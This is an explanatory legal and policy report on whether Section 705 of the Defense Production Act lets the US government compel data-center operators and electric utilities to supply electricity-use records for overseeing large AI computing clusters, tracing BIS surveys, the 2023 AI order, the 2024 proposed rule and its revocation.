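# Using the Defense Production Act to obtain electricity data from data-center operators and utilities

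## What Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a United States statute that lets the President direct and support private industry for the national defense. Congress passed it in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, and had renewed it 53 times by 2023. Section 705 lets the President demand records, reports and sworn testimony from private parties, and a company that willfully refuses commits a crime. Most companies subject to this power encounter it through a questionnaire called an industrial base survey, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, sends to firms in the industry it is studying.

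No known court decision settles whether the government can lawfully use Section 705 to make data-center operators and electric utilities hand over records of electricity use. An overseer of AI might want these records because the computers that train and run large AI models use a lot of power, and use more under heavier load. Meter records therefore provide a rough check on where large computing sites are and how busy they are, and can come from someone other than the AI developer. They do not reveal what the machines are computing. In the Federal Register (2024), BIS gave a related reason for wanting data on AI, saying that the government needed to know how many companies had the hardware to develop the most capable models.

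A colocation provider rents out data-center space, power and cooling to tenants who own the computers. A utility delivers electricity to customers over its wires and bills them for it; some are investor-owned companies, and others are cooperatives or arms of a city government. Metered energy data means electricity use recorded by a meter at a facility or at one tenant's supply, either as monthly totals or as readings at short intervals, such as every fifteen minutes. The respondent is the person or company that must answer a Section 705 demand.

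### The Act and its three working parts

Congress modelled the DPA on two wartime statutes, the First and Second War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a Congressional Research Service history, says the 1942 act already let the President obtain the information, records and reports needed to enforce it. The original DPA had seven titles and was far broader than today's. It let President Truman requisition property, fix wages and prices, force the settlement of some labor disputes and control consumer credit. Congress let the four titles containing those powers lapse in 1953 and repealed them in 2009.

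Titles I, III and VII of the Act remain. Under a December 2025 law, most of the powers in them end on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extends them (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

Section 101, in Title I, lets the President issue priority orders, which require a company to accept a defense contract it is capable of performing and to perform it ahead of its other work. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities. One limit is that the President can control a material's distribution in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the defense need cannot be met without seriously disrupting normal distribution.

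Title I has separate provisions for energy. One subsection of Section 101 covers priority orders meant to maximize domestic energy supplies. In Section 106, Congress designated energy a "strategic and critical material" for the whole Act, but specified that the designation gives the President no new authority over the mandatory allocation or pricing of fuel, electricity or any other form of energy.

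Title III lets the President build up production that the national defense needs by guaranteeing private loans, lending directly, buying goods or committing to buy them, and installing government-owned equipment in private factories. Administrations of both parties have used the Act for much more than weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists the COVID-19 pandemic, clean energy and domestic mineral production among recent presidents' reasons for invoking it. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (October 2026) reported that DPA money was going to energy projects, most recently a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

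Section 705 is in Title VII, the Act's general provisions. The title also contains the Act's definitions, the rules for voluntary agreements among competitors, the review of foreign takeovers of American companies, and a reserve of business executives whom the government can call into service. Three nearby sections matter to anyone who receives a demand under Section 705. Section 704 lets the President issue regulations and orders to carry out the Act, and Section 706 lets the government go to court for an injunction. Section 707 protects anyone who complies with a DPA rule, regulation or order from damages and penalties that result from complying, even if a court later holds the rule or order invalid.

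Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is codified at 50 U.S.C. 4555, in the U.S. Code's title on *War and National Defense*. The Code arranges federal statutes by subject, and it renumbers the Act's three surviving titles as subchapters I, II and III. Older documents, and parts of the current BIS regulations, still cite the same provision as section 2155 of an appendix that no longer exists.

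### Section 705 clause by clause

*The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) sets out the main power in Section 705(a), whose first sentence entitles the President to obtain information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegated this power to the Commerce Department, among others, and Commerce delegated its share to BIS.

Under Section 705, the President may direct a demand to "any person". Congress defined "person" to include individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations and other organized groups, along with their legal successors and representatives. The term also covers state and local governments and their agencies. The definition does not require the person to hold a defense contract or make anything for the military. Congress defined "defense contractor" separately and did not use that term in Section 705.

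**By what means.** The President may act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A regulation can bind a whole class of companies at once, while a subpoena is a formal demand on a named recipient. "Otherwise" leaves room for less formal requests, such as a letter with a form attached. By any of these routes the President can:

- obtain information and require reports;
- require a person to keep records;
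- inspect books, records and other writings, and also premises and property;
- take sworn testimony.

On its face, the second item lets the President tell a company to start keeping a record that it does not keep now, which goes beyond asking for a copy of an existing file.

The President's demand must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforcing or administering the DPA and the regulations and orders under it. That wording gives him wide latitude in what to ask for, but only for the purpose of carrying out this Act.

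The next sentence covers industry studies and is the basis for BIS surveys. Under it, the President's authority includes obtaining information for studies "assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base to support the national ...". The Act's list of definitions includes a similar term, "domestic industrial base", but not "United States industrial base" itself. The "domestic industrial base" means domestic sources that provide, or could reasonably be expected to provide, materials or services to meet national defense requirements in peace, emergency or war.

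"National defense" is on the list, and the Act defines it much more broadly than its ordinary meaning. The core of the definition is "programs for military and energy production or construction". Congress added homeland security, stockpiling, space, and help to foreign countries with their military or critical infrastructure, "and any directly related activity". A second sentence adds emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means physical or digital systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, which here includes economic security and public health. Neenan and Nicastro note that Congress has widened the definition step by step, and with it the reach of the Act's powers.

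The third sentence of subsection (a) requires the President to issue regulations that restrict the power in two ways. A competent authority must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry. The government must also have assurance that "no adequate and authoritative data are available from any Federal or other responsible agency". An official who wants data from a company must therefore first check what other agencies already have.

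The fourth sentence of subsection (a) lets a federal district court order compliance with a subpoena. Under subsection (b), a respondent can leave its original books where it normally keeps them if it supplies a copy certified under oath or agrees with the government on what they contain. Subsection (e) lets anyone under subpoena have a lawyer and make a record of the testimony.

**Penalty.** Anyone convicted of willfully failing to comply with Section 705 or a rule under it faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is small for a large utility or data-center company, but the prison term may be a stronger deterrent.

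**Confidentiality.** Subsection (d) protects information that the President deems confidential or that the person who supplied it asks to keep confidential. Officials may not publish or disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it "is contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who willfully breaks this rule risks the same fine and prison term as a company that refuses to answer.

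### How an ordinary survey runs

The regulations that the statute calls for are in title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part 702 (15 CFR part 702). The Bureau of Industry and Security issued them in 2015. It had received two public comments on its proposal and did not change the text in response. *Definitions*, a page in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), showed that the part's definitions section was in force in June 2026.

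A survey of the drug industry is a good example of the procedure, partly because it has so little to do with weapons. In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a study of active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances in a medicine that produce its effect. According to *BIS To Conduct Assessment Of U.S. Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient Industrial Base* (2024), the request came from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the part of the health department that plans for public health emergencies. It wanted to know where the supply of essential medicines was weak. BIS's landing page for the survey, *U.S. Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient Survey*, includes dependence on a single source or region among its examples of weakness.

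Surveys by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) typically begin with a request from another agency. *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a 2025 BIS filing with the White House budget office, lists the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA among the bureau's usual customers. According to the filing, many such agencies can no longer afford to run large surveys themselves, and unlike BIS, they lack the analysts and the legal authority to make companies answer.

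Staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must check three things before sending out a survey, according to *Industrial Base Surveys*, the bureau's copy of part 702. The survey must have an established scope and purpose, these must fit BIS's authority under the DPA, and the questions must not ask for anything BIS can already get, in adequate form, from another federal agency or other reliable source. In the budget-office filing, BIS described most of what it collects as not available elsewhere. Companies give the Census Bureau some of the same basic facts, but the law bars it from releasing information on particular firms.

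BIS then drafts the questionnaire and tests it with government and university experts and industry representatives. It also needs clearance from the budget office under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a law meant to limit the burden of federal forms. BIS holds a standing clearance for its surveys as a group, so it can skip the slower process of seeking separate approval for each one. The form must show a valid clearance number. If it doesn't, the Act protects a company from any penalty for not answering.

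The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) next sends a letter to firms the government has identified as suppliers or customers of the goods and services used in the industry under study. The letter explains the survey's aims, what the government will do with the results, and how BIS will protect the answers. For the drug-ingredient study, BIS planned to survey hundreds of manufacturers, distributors, suppliers and customers. The questionnaire was an Excel workbook whose first page warned recipients, in capitals, that the law required a response. BIS estimated that a response would take an average of 20 hours, compared with 11 for its surveys generally.

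BIS asked each respondent to name every entity with 5 percent or more of the voting rights in its ultimate parent company, and to list its own facilities with the location, operating status and 2023 capacity utilization of each. Other sections of the workbook covered suppliers, customers, employment, finances, capital equipment and research. The workbook ended with a certification by an authorized official that the answers were complete and correct.

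A company that receives a survey must answer it completely and by the deadline in the letter. If BIS has asked for specific figures and the company sends only aggregates, BIS treats the response as noncompliant. Nor can a company shelter behind a nondisclosure agreement with a customer or supplier, because in BIS's view the statutory duty to respond overrides any private contract. BIS may excuse a recipient that:

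- has no physical presence in the United States;
- has no direct or indirect association with the subject of the survey (merely using or buying the products counts as an association);
- closed more than a year ago, or has been in business for less than a year.

It may also excuse a recipient if answering would be impractical or unduly time-consuming. Extensions are generally for two weeks at most, and requesting an extension or exemption does not suspend the deadline.

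If a recipient does not respond adequately, BIS can subpoena the same information, and the government can then go to court. How often it gets that far is unclear. Failing to respond can lead to prison, yet BIS's own cost estimate assumes that only 75 percent of the 28,000 survey forms it sends out each year come back.

BIS usually delivers its report to the agency that requested it within 12 to 18 months of the request. It treats every response as confidential, whether or not the company has asked it to, and shares data outside the government only in aggregate form. For the drug-ingredient study, it promised a public version by summer 2026 and told the industry that this was a one-time collection. The standard BIS survey is a snapshot that covers three years of past data and an estimate for one year ahead.

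BIS used this method for more than 60 assessments and 150 surveys between 1986 and July 2024, and still uses it. On 16 November 2026, notices began going out for a survey of about 500 entities involved in additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. Newsroom America, in *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026), reported that the Department of War and BIS were running it jointly under Section 705, with questions on machine utilization, capital spending and supply lines. BIS's 2025 filing lists some surveys from the preceding few years. Most cover predictable subjects, such as flu vaccines and older types of computer chip, but one is a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment". In January 2024, BIS had sent a mandatory survey to companies developing advanced AI models.

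## The AI computing-cluster reports and their end in 2025

The January 2024 survey grew out of Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 AI order), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. In section 4.2(a), he gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start using the DPA to make companies report on advanced AI. Nothing public shows that Commerce asked anyone for electricity records under this instruction. But the order called for the location and computing power of the largest AI computing clusters, which is much of what an overseer would try to work out from meter readings.

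### What the 2023 order required

Section 4.2(a), printed in the Federal Register (2023), required companies developing advanced AI models to report on those models. It separately required anyone with a large enough computing cluster to report the cluster.

The developer duty applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to. Such a model is a broadly trained AI model with at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It performs well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Developers had to report their training activities and how they protected them from attack, as well as who owned and held the model's weights and how they guarded those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers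 look for flaws and dangerous capabilities.

The reporting duty for clusters was shorter than the one for AI developers and applied to more people. Companies, individuals and other organizations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report that they did so, along with each cluster's location and the total computing power available in it. Biden did not mention electricity in this duty. He also left out the words "on an ongoing basis," which he had used in the duty for developers.

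The two duties could fall on different companies for the same machines. If a developer rented a cluster from a cloud company, the developer would report its training and the cloud company would report the cluster. The order did not define "possess", so it was unclear whether a colocation provider possessed a cluster that its tenants owned.

Biden left the thresholds to the Commerce Department, which had to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Until Commerce set them, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered any cluster that was housed in a single data center, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

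These were high thresholds. At its full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations, and real training runs fall well short of full speed. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training, so a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. The chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts at their maximum of 700 watts each. The threshold does not correspond to a fixed number of megawatts, because newer chips do more work per watt and even an H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which the order did not exclude.

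Elsewhere in section 4.2, Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. This is closer to a demand on a utility or colocation provider than anything in section 4.2(a), because a supplier would be reporting on its customer's activity. But for these rules Biden invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law for dealing with foreign threats, rather than the DPA. He may have chosen it simply because the customers were foreign, but the cloud provision is still not a precedent for using the DPA to make a supplier report on a customer.

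### The survey of 26 January 2024

BIS issued its survey two days before the 90-day deadline. It later explained in the Federal Register that the survey was mandatory and went to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. BIS described the answers as responsive to section 4.2(a), but did not distinguish the reporting duty for model developers from the one for computing clusters.

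That choice of recipients limits what the survey could reveal about clusters. BIS's description does not cover a company that owned a large cluster but had no plans for its own model. Any cluster reports BIS received probably came from AI developers, most likely about machines they owned or used themselves. Nothing suggests that BIS surveyed a utility, or a colocation provider as such.

Officials gave differing accounts of whether the survey covered clusters. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo discussed the survey at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford University the day BIS issued it. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), she said that companies would have to tell the government about models trained with a significant amount of computing power, and about their safety testing. Stanford HAI, a university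 institute that tracked how agencies carried out the order, noted that she did not explicitly mention clusters.

Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) went further, announcing that Commerce had used the DPA to compel reports from developers and that these companies must also report large clusters able to train the most powerful systems. Stanford HAI still rated the cluster-reporting requirement as in progress. Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to comply, and full implementation would require continued data collection despite pushback from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress. The link between the White House's announcement and the survey was also unclear for months. Mayer Brown (2024), another law firm, inferred it in September from the text of BIS's proposed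 rule.

Public accounts of the survey describe its subjects but don't reproduce its questions. No account mentions a question about electricity, though BIS could have included one, since many of its surveys cover facilities and capacity.

BIS does not appear to have published any results, which is unsurprising given the confidentiality rule in Section 705(d). Thea Kendler, then the Commerce official in charge of export administration, testified in July 2024 that the bureau's DPA surveys were "highly confidential and bespoke" and informed its use of export controls. In her testimony, printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026), she was describing BIS surveys generally and did not single out the one on AI.

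The closest thing to a published finding is BIS's estimate in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024. That range is oddly wide for an agency that had just surveyed the industry. BIS also wrote that the computing threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use, citing a public tally by the research group Epoch AI. The survey may or may not have given BIS a much clearer picture than it was willing to publish.

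### The 2024 proposed rule

On 9 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a plan to make AI reporting a standing requirement. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the January survey a pilot and said the new requirement would apply to leading AI developers and cloud providers.

The proposal would have added a section, 702.7, to the regulations on industrial base surveys. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024), under the existing regulations nobody has to respond until BIS issues a survey. Under the proposal, a company that crossed a threshold would have had to report every quarter without being asked.

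BIS kept the order's main computing thresholds but changed some of the other conditions:

| Condition | 2023 interim threshold | 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training an AI model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's theoretical maximum speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
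| Network speed within the cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of the machines | A single data center | No such condition |

"Without sparsity" excludes the higher speeds that chipmakers advertise for calculations that let the chip skip zeros. Raising the network threshold would have exempted clusters with slower connections. Dropping the single-site condition would have covered more clusters, because machines in separate buildings might then count as one cluster if the links between them were fast enough. An overseer checking such a cluster against electricity records would need readings from every site, possibly from more than one utility.

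BIS also departed from the wording of Biden's order. The order covered anyone who possessed a cluster, while the text of section 702.7 covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. Read strictly, those words describe getting a cluster, so a company that already had one and was not adding to it might have had nothing to report. BIS may not have intended this, because its explanation of the rule followed the order and referred to companies that possess clusters.

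By the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would have had to email BIS about any covered training run or cluster, including those it planned for the six months after the deadline. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to fix any notice or answer that BIS found incomplete, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification, with extensions available on request.

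After its last covered activity, a company had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report. Companies that had fully answered the January survey had to report only what had changed since then.

BIS estimated that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 respondents, that would be about 333 hours each, compared with the 11 hours BIS expects a typical survey response to take. BIS described the companies above the thresholds as "well-resourced technology companies" and thought they fitted best in the industry category for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, which does not include electric utilities.

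BIS based the proposal on the needs of the defense industry. It argued that makers of military equipment already used AI and would come to depend on dual-use foundation models. The government therefore had to know who could build these models, whether they were reliable enough for defense work, and how well their developers protected them from theft and cyberattack. It also had to prepare for foreign adversaries or non-state actors using such models to threaten the national defense, for example by developing weapons. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* noted that the information could also be used to guide government funding for AI development.

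Public reaction was divided. The Mercatus Center, a research center that favors free markets, objected that Biden had stretched the DPA beyond its text and history. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, wanted BIS to go further. Its comment, *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), called for broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for employees of AI companies, and a registry of chips to track large concentrations of computing hardware. Like electricity records, a chip registry could help reveal a cluster that nobody had reported.

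### Whether the rule could have reached electricity use

Under the proposal, BIS had to ask every company that reported a covered activity about four topics:

- activities related to training or producing dual-use foundation models, and the security of the training process;
- who owns and holds the models' weights, and how they are protected;
- the results of red-team tests and the company's safety measures;
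- other information on the safety and reliability of the models, or on activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

None of these mentions electricity. The list also leaves out the location and computing power of clusters, which Biden had told Commerce to collect and which BIS discussed in its explanation of the rule. The omission matters because BIS wrote that its questions must address the listed topics "but may not be limited to" them.

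BIS would have needed that flexibility just to carry out the cluster duty. A company that owned a large cluster, rented it out and trained no models would have had little or nothing to report about model weights or red-team tests, and BIS acknowledged that the model-related duties applied to cluster owners only if they were also developers. To learn where such a company's cluster was and how powerful it was, BIS would have had to rely on the national security part of the fourth topic or on the words "may not be limited to".

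If those words allowed a question about a cluster's computing power, they probably also allowed one about its electricity use. BIS could have defended the electricity question as a check on the computing figure, since the two are closely related. The order also provides some support, because it introduced location and computing power with the word "including", which normally signals an incomplete list. A company could have replied that BIS had given no notice of such a question and that every listed topic concerned AI models or security risks. That reply would be weaker from a cluster owner, because most of the list was irrelevant to it.

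This reasoning only works for companies that were already answering BIS's questions, because the phrase "may not be limited to" could expand the subjects covered but not the set of companies questioned. BIS would send questions to a company only after that company had reported a covered training run or cluster. An electric utility was a "covered U.S. person" under the rule, which defined the term to include any entity organized under American law. But a utility that trains no large models and has no large cluster would have had nothing to report, so BIS would never have sent it questions. The same is true of a colocation provider, unless housing a tenant's cluster counts as coming into possession of it.

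The rule provided only for written answers after a quarterly notice, so it would not have produced a live feed from a meter either. BIS might have asked a cluster owner for monthly totals or a file of past fifteen-minute readings. The ordinary limits on BIS surveys would also have applied, including the ban on asking for data the government can already get in adequate form. BIS planned to run the AI reports under its standing clearance from the White House budget office. It described the surveys covered by that clearance as mostly standard questions, sometimes with "a few non-standard questions" added. A request for detailed meter data would have been non-standard and fairly demanding.

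### Revocation and after

BIS had not finished the rule when Biden left office. President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148, which also rescinded other Biden orders.

The revocation ended the instruction to Commerce to collect the reports, but it did not change Section 705. In the proposed rule, BIS had cited three sources of authority: the DPA, the 2012 order that delegates DPA powers to Commerce and other departments, and the 2023 AI order. Trump revoked only the last. BIS no longer had a presidential order that specifically called for reports on AI clusters, although it had surveyed other industries for decades without an order that specific.

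Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing his advisers on science, AI and national security to review, with the agencies concerned, all actions taken under the revoked order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with his new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. No published outcome of this review appears to cover the survey or the proposed rule.

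BIS seems never to have formally withdrawn the rule. No withdrawal notice is known, although the evidence is thin. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed, using a copy of the text from November 2024. FR Tracker (2024) also lists it as proposed, with comments closed on 11 October 2024. Such listings can go out of date. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) shows that the AI regulation the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 was a different one, a draft that would have restricted exports of AI chips.

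Companies never had to file a quarterly report under the proposed rule, because a proposed rule does not bind anyone. Whether the proposal is dead or merely abandoned therefore makes little difference to them. To bring it back, BIS would have to issue a final rule and justify it without the 2023 AI order.

It is harder to say whether any reporting continued outside the rule, but the BIS survey was most likely a one-time collection, with no continuing reports for Trump to end. BIS said that it had already issued the survey and that companies had completed it, and it proposed a new rule to get regular updates. The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote in its summary of the proposal that the pilot survey program had concluded. In January 2024, however, officials had talked as if the duty were a continuing one. Raimondo, as quoted by Stanford HAI, said that companies would have to report "every time they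 train a new large language model".

That is an inference, and it would be hard to check from outside because BIS can survey a handful of companies under Section 705 without a new regulation, and it keeps the answers confidential. BIS has continued to use Section 705 for other industries, as in the 3D-printing survey. It may also have sent AI developers a follow-up survey after January 2025, but there is no known public evidence of one.

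No later order appears to have revived the cluster reports. In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14318 to speed up federal permits for data centers. He defined a data center project as a facility needing more than 100 megawatts of new electricity load for AI work. He used that figure to decide which projects could get faster permits, and did not require operators to report how much power they went on to use.

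Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, came closer to the subject of the 2023 AI order. It asks developers of advanced models to let the government examine them for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners, and directs agencies to set up a way for companies to disclose their models. Participation in both is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service noted that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the 2023 AI order, but the tasks it lists do not include reports on computing clusters. A presidential memorandum issued three days later directs national security agencies to work with industry on data center security, which could include sharing information but falls well short of mandatory reporting.

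The administration has occasionally been willing to compel an AI company. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. But it generally prefers voluntary agreements, and on 29 September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed one at the White House. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that at the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

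The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and backed a rapid expansion of data centers. An audit under the accord might examine a company's computing sites, but nothing in these accounts suggests that companies agreed to tell the government where their clusters are, how powerful they are or how much electricity they use.

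## The case that Section 705 already covers operators and utilities

The 2024 proposed rule would not have covered electric utilities because BIS wrote it for companies that train large models or own large computing clusters. Section 705 has no such limit, so the government could argue that BIS used only part of the authority Congress gave the President.

No agency or legal author appears to have argued that Section 705 already covers utilities. The argument would rest on the text of the Act, BIS's reasons for questioning AI companies, and earlier surveys of telephone companies and nuclear plants. Applying these sources to a colocation provider or a utility is an inference, and some apply much better than others.

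### Any person, but not any purpose

The Act's definition of "person" covers every kind of data-center operator and utility at issue. Colocation providers and investor-owned utilities are usually corporations or partnerships. An electric cooperative is an association, and a city's power department is a local government agency.

Congress put limits on other DPA powers that it left out of Section 705. Under Section 101, the President can force a contract only on someone he finds capable of performing it. Before buying goods under Title III, he must normally determine that they are essential to the national defense and that industry won't supply them in time without his help. He doesn't have to make a comparable finding to demand information under Section 705. This difference suggests that Congress meant the information power to be broad, perhaps because answering questions usually costs a company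 much less than rearranging its production.

The President also has discretion over what information is "necessary or appropriate", so a company would probably lose if it argued only that the government could manage without its records. However, a separate rule stops officials from asking for data if another agency already has adequate data.

One objection is that even though the government can seek information from "any person," the information must still help it enforce or administer the DPA. The President has discretion over how useful the information must be, but he can't use that discretion to add new purposes to the Act. For example, if an agency wanted meter readings solely to catch companies training large models in secret, it would struggle to explain which part of the Act it was administering, because the DPA doesn't forbid or license AI training.

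This objection is sound. The government can still make its case, but it must connect its demand to one of the DPA's purposes. A study of the industrial base is the most promising option.

### Electricity as a limit on AI capacity

Congress expressly included industrial base studies in Section 705. An official can conduct one just to learn what an industry could supply, without having a priority order or a purchase in mind.

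BIS relied on this in 2024, when it argued that defense manufacturers would need dual-use foundation models. It wrote in the Federal Register that such models could help military vehicles, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software work in more environments and cope better with unexpected signals and attacks, and that other countries were already working to build them into their defenses. BIS argued that the government therefore had to be ready to ensure that American manufacturers could get the models, so BIS wanted to count the companies able to develop them.

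BIS supported the argument by citing the Act's finding that military production depends partly on how competitive the wider economy is. This finding helped BIS justify studying commercial AI companies, including those that sold nothing to the military.

The argument can be extended to electricity because chips produce nothing without power and a building that can cool them. If a company owns 100,000 chips but has power for only half of them, a survey that counts only chips will overstate what the company can supply. BIS treated hardware as relevant because companies can't develop models without it, and the same is true of power. The Act's statement of policy adds a little more support, since it directs agencies that buy for the national defense to assess the industrial base continuously, including its suppliers and materials.

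A utility could reply that an industry's capability is the most it can do, while meter data show only what the industry did. For example, if a data center has a contract for 100 megawatts and uses 43,200 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month, its average load is 60 megawatts, but a study of capability would seem to need only the 100-megawatt figure.

BIS has a good answer to this, because it often asks manufacturers how much of their capacity they use, as it did in the drug-ingredient survey. Calculating the equivalent figure for a data center requires both numbers. The unused 40 megawatts might be available for defense work in an emergency, or the operator might be holding it for a tenant that has not moved in. BIS could see from monthly totals that the capacity is unused, and fifteen-minute readings would do little to show why.

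BIS's other reasons for questioning AI companies are less useful here:

| What BIS wanted to know in 2024 | What a colocation provider could add | What a utility could add |
|---|---|---|
| Whether enough companies can develop the models | Space, power and cooling, both used and available | Power delivered to each site, and how much more it could deliver |
| Whether the models are safe and reliable | Nothing, unless it also develops models | Nothing |
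| Whether developers protect the models from attack | Physical security of the building | Very little |
| Whether adversaries could use such models to cause harm | Perhaps the identity of a tenant with a large cluster | Perhaps signs of an unreported cluster |

The last row would interest an overseer of AI most, but it only weakly supports a demand. BIS said it would use the information on dangerous capabilities to decide whether to invest in the defense industrial base and whether safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate. It didn't mention searching for unreported clusters. If an agency were really trying to find them, a respondent could argue that the industry study was a pretext.

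Another difficulty is that, on a strict reading of the Act's definitions, most utilities and colocation providers are not part of the "domestic industrial base". The base is made up of domestic sources, and the Act defines a "domestic source" by the work a business does under a federal contract for a critical component or critical technology item.

The government could reply that Section 705 refers instead to the "United States industrial base", which is undefined. Its better argument is that a respondent doesn't have to belong to the industry under study. A utility can know a lot about how much computing AI companies could run, and BIS routinely surveys an industry's suppliers and customers.

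### Surveys of network operators and nuclear plants

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already used Section 705 to question companies that run data centers. In 2011, at the Defense Department's request, it surveyed the operators of the country's communications networks. BIS's *Supporting Statement*, filed to justify the survey, said the department was worried that the global market in network equipment put its information and weapons systems at risk. BIS planned to question about 900 companies once and expected each to spend 14 hours on its answers.

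The survey form, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *National Security Assessment*, listed data centers among the services a company could say it provided. It also listed "co-location" as a type of network facility, but in the context of sites where networks connect to each other, a narrower category than today's colocation business. In a summary of the study, also titled *National Security Assessment*, BIS counted 89 network operators that had supplied information, including data center operators.

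For that survey, BIS questioned the companies that ran commercial networks because the military depended on those networks, and the reason for surveying power suppliers would be similar. With AI the chain of dependence is longer, because the military would depend on a model, the model on a cluster, and the cluster on a utility. Section 705 does not specify how long such a chain can be, but each added link makes a survey look less like a study of defense capability.

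The survey asked about foreign-made equipment and any "unauthorized electronic hardware" on the companies' networks. The Washington Examiner's *Obama invokes Cold-War law to unmask Chinese telecom spyware* reported that AT&T and Verizon were among those compelled to answer. According to Fierce Network's *Commerce Department probed carriers over Chinese equipment security concerns*, two industry associations complained to the commerce secretary that they didn't know how the government would use and share the data. They said the use of the DPA made their concerns worse, since carriers had traditionally provided such information voluntarily. In the passages Fierce Network quoted, the associations did not argue that the Act excluded network operators. The dispute does not seem to have reached a court.

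BIS has very likely also asked power companies for electricity data. During an investigation of uranium imports that began in 2018, it drafted a questionnaire for nuclear plant operators. The draft, *Section 232 National Security Investigation*, cited Section 705 as the law that made a response mandatory and asked for each plant's total 2018 output in megawatt-hours. The investigation's final report (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019) lists a survey of the nuclear power industry as an appendix, which suggests that BIS sent some version of the questionnaire.

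That is the closest known precedent for a demand on utilities, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked how much electricity the companies generated, not how much any customer used. BIS also cited a second authority for the uranium surveys alongside the Defense Production Act. This was Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the Commerce Department investigate whether imports threaten national security. A BIS survey on transformers and the special steel inside them, which asked manufacturers about their support for critical infrastructure, was also part of a Section 232 investigation.

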